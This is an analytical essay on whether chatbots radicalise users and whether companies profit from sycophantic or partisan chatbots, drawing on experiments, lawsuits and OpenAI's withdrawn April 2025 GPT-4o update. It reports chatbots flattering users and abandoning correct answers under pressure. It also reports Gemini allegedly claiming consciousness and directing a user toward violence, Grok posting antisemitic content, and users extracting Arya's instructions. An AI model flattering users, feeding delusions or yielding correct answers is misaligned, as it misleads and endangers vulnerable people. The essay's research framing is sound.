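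Some journalists think chatbots can drive people towards violence. Luke Barnes's June 2026 article in The New Republic, *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, opens with the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man. Its account of him is based on a lawsuit his family filed against Google, which makes Gemini.

According to Barnes, Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as planning travel. After he switched to its voice mode, Gemini told him that it was conscious and in love with him, and persuaded him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness. On 29 September it gave him an "assignment" to go to Miami International Airport and destroy a truck carrying a humanoid robot, along with all records and witnesses. He went, but no truck appeared. By October he had taken his own life.

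Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are "not perfect", despite the resources it spends on keeping users grounded in reality. Google didn't deny in its reply that the conversations took place, so the dispute is over what they meant and whether they caused what Gavalas did. The family alleges in a lawsuit that Google designed Gemini to maximise engagement through emotional dependency, but no court has found this to be true.

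Barnes presents the case as an example of a chatbot starting radicalisation rather than just assisting it. If the family's account is right, a chatbot can bring someone close to violence even when no extremist group or website is involved. But the beliefs in this case closely match the delusions that Au Yeung and colleagues reviewed. Gavalas came to see federal agents as enemies, but nothing in the account suggests loyalty to a party, a nation or any other group of people. The case is evidence about delusion and possible violence more than about in-group bias.

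Cases can't show how common such an effect is, because they reach the public only when something terrible happens and somebody finds the chat logs. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and one in a million of them would plan an attack each year with or without it. Reporters could find disturbing conversations in the accounts of some of those roughly 100 people even if the chatbot had no effect on them. If conversations with the chatbot dissuaded another 50 people from violence, hardly anyone would hear about it. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare the rate of violence among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

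Surveys don't establish how common these experiences are. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, one person in seven reported having a friend who had reality-distorting experiences from using AI. The share of people affected could be much smaller, because one affected person may have many friends who notice. If everyone knew 15 people well enough to tell, and the cases were spread evenly, a rate of one in a hundred would produce this result. Respondents were also judging their friends' state of mind without medical training, and some may have counted a friend who was merely very enthusiastic about AI.

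## What firms gain and lose from agreeable or partisan chatbots

The effects found in experiments could grow if companies earn more by making chatbots take the user's side. The argument that companies do earn more this way has four premises: users prefer agreement, agreement makes them use a chatbot more, more use brings in more money, and companies respond by building chatbots that agree. There is some evidence for each premise, but most of it shows only that companies gain more from agreement than from criticism. It doesn't show that they would gain from making today's chatbots even more agreeable.

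### The economics of slanted news

In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer made a similar argument about newspapers. They modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers that can slant stories to please them. If all readers share a belief, every paper slants towards it, and competition lowers prices without making papers more accurate. If readers disagree, competing papers divide the market and can become more extreme than their readers, because similar papers have to compete on price.

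Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested the idea on American daily newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They scored each newspaper by how often it used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, a method that Wang and colleagues later adapted for Reddit comments. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less.

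Slant can be profitable even if readers want only the truth. In an earlier model, *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro assumed that readers can't directly observe a newspaper's quality. Readers reasonably judge a report to be more reliable when it fits what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants to look accurate slants its reports towards those beliefs. It slants them less when readers are likely to find out later what really happened. Cheng and Reshidi's model of a company that avoids surprising answers works in a similar way.

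Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can give each person a different text. Suppose a town has 60 Greens and 40 Oranges, and each of them pays only for a source that agrees with them. A newspaper with one edition can please either the Greens or the Oranges, but a chatbot can agree with each person and keep all 100 customers. Users of the same chatbot might therefore end up in separate echo chambers.

But people use chatbots for many things besides politics. Someone who relies on one for programming and tax questions has a reason to keep the most capable model even if its political answers annoy them.

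### Do users want more agreement?

Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones. But a company whose chatbot already agrees with users needs to know whether users would prefer one that agreed even more.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in their experiment on 30 decisions. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it had been from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would act on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants.

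Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). The choice of model had a larger effect, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. This suggests that companies can win more loyalty by improving a model than by adding flattery.

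Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern on topics closer to politics. They created four versions of a chatbot running on GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate, while remaining respectful. Another was told to be mildly sycophantic, a third to be strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. Each of the 200 participants used one version to discuss three proposals: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

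The first two columns of figures in the table come from separate tests without participants. They show how often each version accepted a user's assumptions without questioning them, and how often it was still correct after a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The last two columns come from the discussions.

| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after pressure | Discussions that left the participant's opinion more extreme | Average exchanges per discussion |
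|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 19% | 3.57 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | 28% | 3.38 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 28% | 3.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 26% | 3.28 |

Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which participants also trusted more. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

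These results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, who compared an agreeable chatbot with a disagreeable one rather than an ordinary one. An ordinary chatbot is already agreeable. In three tests where 50% would be neutral, Naveed and Fain's ordinary version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

User approval therefore seems to rise as a chatbot goes from criticising users to agreeing with them, then level off at about the point current products have reached. If so, companies gain little by adding flattery but risk losing users by removing it.

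An average can hide people who want more flattery than the rest. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot by presenting weak ideas or pretending to be someone else. But people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming answers. Strong partisans might also want more agreement than most users do. None of these studies tested whether people would return more often to a chatbot that praised their party.

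### Which decisions people bring to AI

Even if the average user doesn't want more flattery, people might consult chatbots mainly about subjects where flattery does the most harm. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants, before nine of their ten decisions, whether they would rather discuss that decision or a later one with a chatbot.

Participants wanted AI help more often with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral or strategic ones. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings at least as much on decisions where they wanted its help as on other decisions. So participants showed no sign of choosing AI for decisions where it would divide them.

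Everyone had the same number of conversations, so the question covered only which decisions people would discuss. It can't show who would start using a chatbot for politics.

### Does agreement keep people talking?

In Naveed and Fain's discussions, the number of exchanges did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot, and the strongly sycophantic version had the lowest average. This is only weak evidence against the idea that agreement prolongs a conversation, because the discussions were limited to seven exchanges and the participants were paid.

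*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had talked to chatbots for months. Their chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and their logs showed signs of delusion. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as claims that the chatbot was conscious. The researchers then estimated how many more messages followed when a feature was present, allowing for how far into the conversation the message came.

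When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest in a message, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious, exaggerated its abilities or told users that they or their ideas had great significance. The chatbot attributed such significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages.

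These results don't show that the chatbot's messages caused the longer conversations, because someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably keep talking to it whatever it writes next. The sample includes only people who came to harm, so we can't tell whether the same messages would hold an ordinary user's attention. None of the 28 features concerned praise for the user's party or contempt for another group.

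### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence on agreement and repeated use comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training a sycophantic model update. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

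OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. The model did well on prepared questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small share of them received the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Even a sycophancy test might have missed the change, as simulations by Williams and colleagues had suggested a few months earlier.

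OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A chatbot that fuels anger could plausibly make someone more hostile to an out-group, but OpenAI doesn't say who the anger was directed at.

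For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to four employees, users in an A/B test preferred the answers of a new version, called HH by staff, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

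The A/B test supports the premise that agreement raises use, because it compared similar groups of real users who hadn't chosen their version. However, the employees gave no figure for the increase, and HH differed from the earlier version in more than flattery. OpenAI had also been trying to improve HH's answers on science and coding. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred a newer model even without any extra flattery, so better answers could explain some or all of the increase in daily use.

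ChatGPT's most vocal users also began complaining about HH's flattery almost as soon as it came out. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A small increase in daily use during a test can be misleading if people tire of the praise or start sharing screenshots of it.

OpenAI continued to face the same trade-off. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to his message, he told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

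These sources show that OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it. A company spokeswoman defended this aim by saying that return visits show the product is useful. The sources don't show that OpenAI intended to make the model sycophantic, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. They also don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI was trying to strengthen users' loyalty to a party or another group. It is reasonable to infer that pressure to raise daily use could lead a company back towards flattery, but these sources don't document it.

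### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI did not start showing ads in ChatGPT until February 2026, so advertising can't explain the GPT-4o update. But a company that relies on subscriptions also wants people to come back, because someone who stops using a chatbot will probably stop paying for it.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising. More use brings in more money from developers, but subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however long they talk, and every extra answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. Heavy use by subscribers is therefore profitable only if it makes them more likely to keep paying or move to a more expensive plan.

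Advertising gives OpenAI a more direct reason to want long conversations. Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, so longer conversations have more places for them. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the company doesn't show ads to users on the Plus, Pro and business plans or to users it identifies as under 18. Advertisers can pay each time an ad appears or each time someone clicks on it.

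When advertisers pay per click, revenue depends less on how long people spend using a chatbot. OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Someone who asks one question about running shoes and clicks on an ad may bring in more money than someone who argues about immigration for an hour. By August 2026, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, not for views.

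Political conversations may earn even less from ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics during the first test. It still promises in its advertiser guide to keep ads out of "sensitive user contexts". Under such rules, a chatbot that agrees with a user's politics can raise ad revenue only indirectly, if the user returns to ask about something else.

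OpenAI's advertising business is small compared with the rest of the company but is growing quickly. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year, reached $1 billion in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it had risen to $2 billion before the November holiday sales and to $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, though the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising would be roughly 6% of the business at the $2 billion rate and 9% at the $3 billion rate. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

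OpenAI earns roughly $2 a year from ads per ChatGPT user, based on ad revenue of $2 billion a year and more than a billion weekly users in August. The figure is higher for people who see ads, because the user count includes paying subscribers and people in countries without ads. But an American who moves from the free version to Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $8 a month, or $96 a year. OpenAI therefore still gains much more from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing that user a few more ads.

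OpenAI says in its advertising principles that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that the company doesn't "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The second claim is compatible with the October 2025 goal, since a company can try to bring people back every day without trying to lengthen each visit. But daily use is also a form of engagement, and flattery might increase it.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers create an incentive to increase how long and how often people use it, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026), the company promoted its promise to keep Claude ad-free with a Super Bowl commercial that mocked its rivals.

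### Have chatbots become more sycophantic?

If companies could always earn more by adding flattery, newer models should agree with users more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sent each model the opening messages from their experiment, two for each decision, and scored its replies the same way they had scored the experiment's conversations.

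Every model raised more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supportive considerations has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not a significant trend. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering version.

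The comparison could have missed some changes. It covered only the first reply and used developer access, which doesn't always match what consumers see. The researchers counted the 27% of replies that raised no considerations on either side as evenly balanced, which may have hidden some differences between models. The questions were about economic decisions such as investing and sharing money, so the results don't show whether models have become more willing to take a user's side in politics.

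Every model is sycophantic, but newer ones are no more so than those from 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies towards more sycophancy. Companies could still be responding to what users like. If user approval levels off at the current amount of agreement, a company that follows approval would raise sycophancy to that point and then stop, which could explain why newer models are no more sycophantic.

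### Chatbots sold on a political identity

A few companies have openly built chatbots for people who dislike the politics of other chatbots. Elon Musk has promoted Grok, which his company xAI developed, as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". Gab, a social network popular with the far right, offers a chatbot called Arya. In 2024, users got Arya to reveal its instructions, which included believing that the 2020 US election was rigged and that climate change is a scam.

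In these cases the companies' political intent is much better documented than OpenAI's intentions about flattery. However, a chatbot with a fixed political position doesn't necessarily agree with its user. A liberal who asks Grok about taxes may get a conservative answer, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would give a liberal one. Partisan chatbots create echo chambers mainly when people choose one that shares their views.

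There is some evidence that partisan chatbots attract users who share their politics. In the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, Grok appealed more to Republicans and Claude more to Democrats. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude as a liberal product, so users can sort themselves by party without a company intending it. But Grok still has far fewer American users than ChatGPT. The audience for Gab's chatbot, Arya, is probably much smaller still and consists largely of people who had already chosen Gab for its politics.

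These small audiences suggest that political identity is not yet a strong reason to choose a chatbot. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers choose newspapers only on slant and price, but chatbot users also care about how well a model writes, searches and programs. A partisan company has to match its rivals on all of these or settle for a small group of users who care most about politics.

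A chatbot with a known political identity could affect its users' feelings more strongly than an unlabelled one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, affective polarisation rose after participants talked with an ally who agreed with them, and a conservative who regards Grok as an ally may have similar conversations. But those participants talked to an invented partisan for only a few minutes, so researchers would need to test a real partisan product to learn whether its regular users respond the same way.

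### What agreement and partisanship can cost

A partisan image can quickly harm a chatbot's maker. In published instructions from July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. The company removed the instruction and apologised.

Sycophancy also creates legal risks. Moore and colleagues note that campaign groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 over alleged harms including dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". These threats give companies a strong reason to prevent the worst harm to individuals. They do less to discourage flattery that makes someone slightly more partisan, because that person is unlikely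 to see it as an injury or sue over it.

Business customers also have reasons to object to sycophancy. A firm that uses a chatbot to check contracts or code loses money if the chatbot approves mistakes. In Noshin and colleagues' Reddit data, one person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up complained that it supported every suggestion, including deliberately bad ones. Firms with customers from both political parties would presumably also avoid a chatbot that insults either party. OpenAI has to take such complaints seriously because it earns money from businesses and developers as well as consumers.

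The strength of this pressure is harder to judge, because customers may not notice the problem. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions that gave no hint of the user's opinion. The differences appeared only when a user pushed for a wrong answer. A company that compared chatbots on neutral questions would therefore have rated the most sycophantic version as highly as the objective one. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions. But the emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, and bad advice may do more harm in harder work.

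Burn-Murdoch argued that AI companies have commercial reasons to be accurate, and these complaints support him for work that users can check, such as code, whose flaws a programmer soon discovers by running it. But a voter who asks about a political issue may never find out that a chatbot left out the best arguments for the other side. Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model implies that slant will last longest where users can't check the answers.

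The US government has used its purchasing power to discourage political slant. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a financial reason not to sell the government a model with a fixed political position.

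But the order exempts judgements that the user's prompt asks for or that the user can readily see. It targets a model that gives everybody the same partisan answer. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that starts out neutral and then adapts to each user's politics, even though such a chatbot could do more to keep both parties convinced that they are right.
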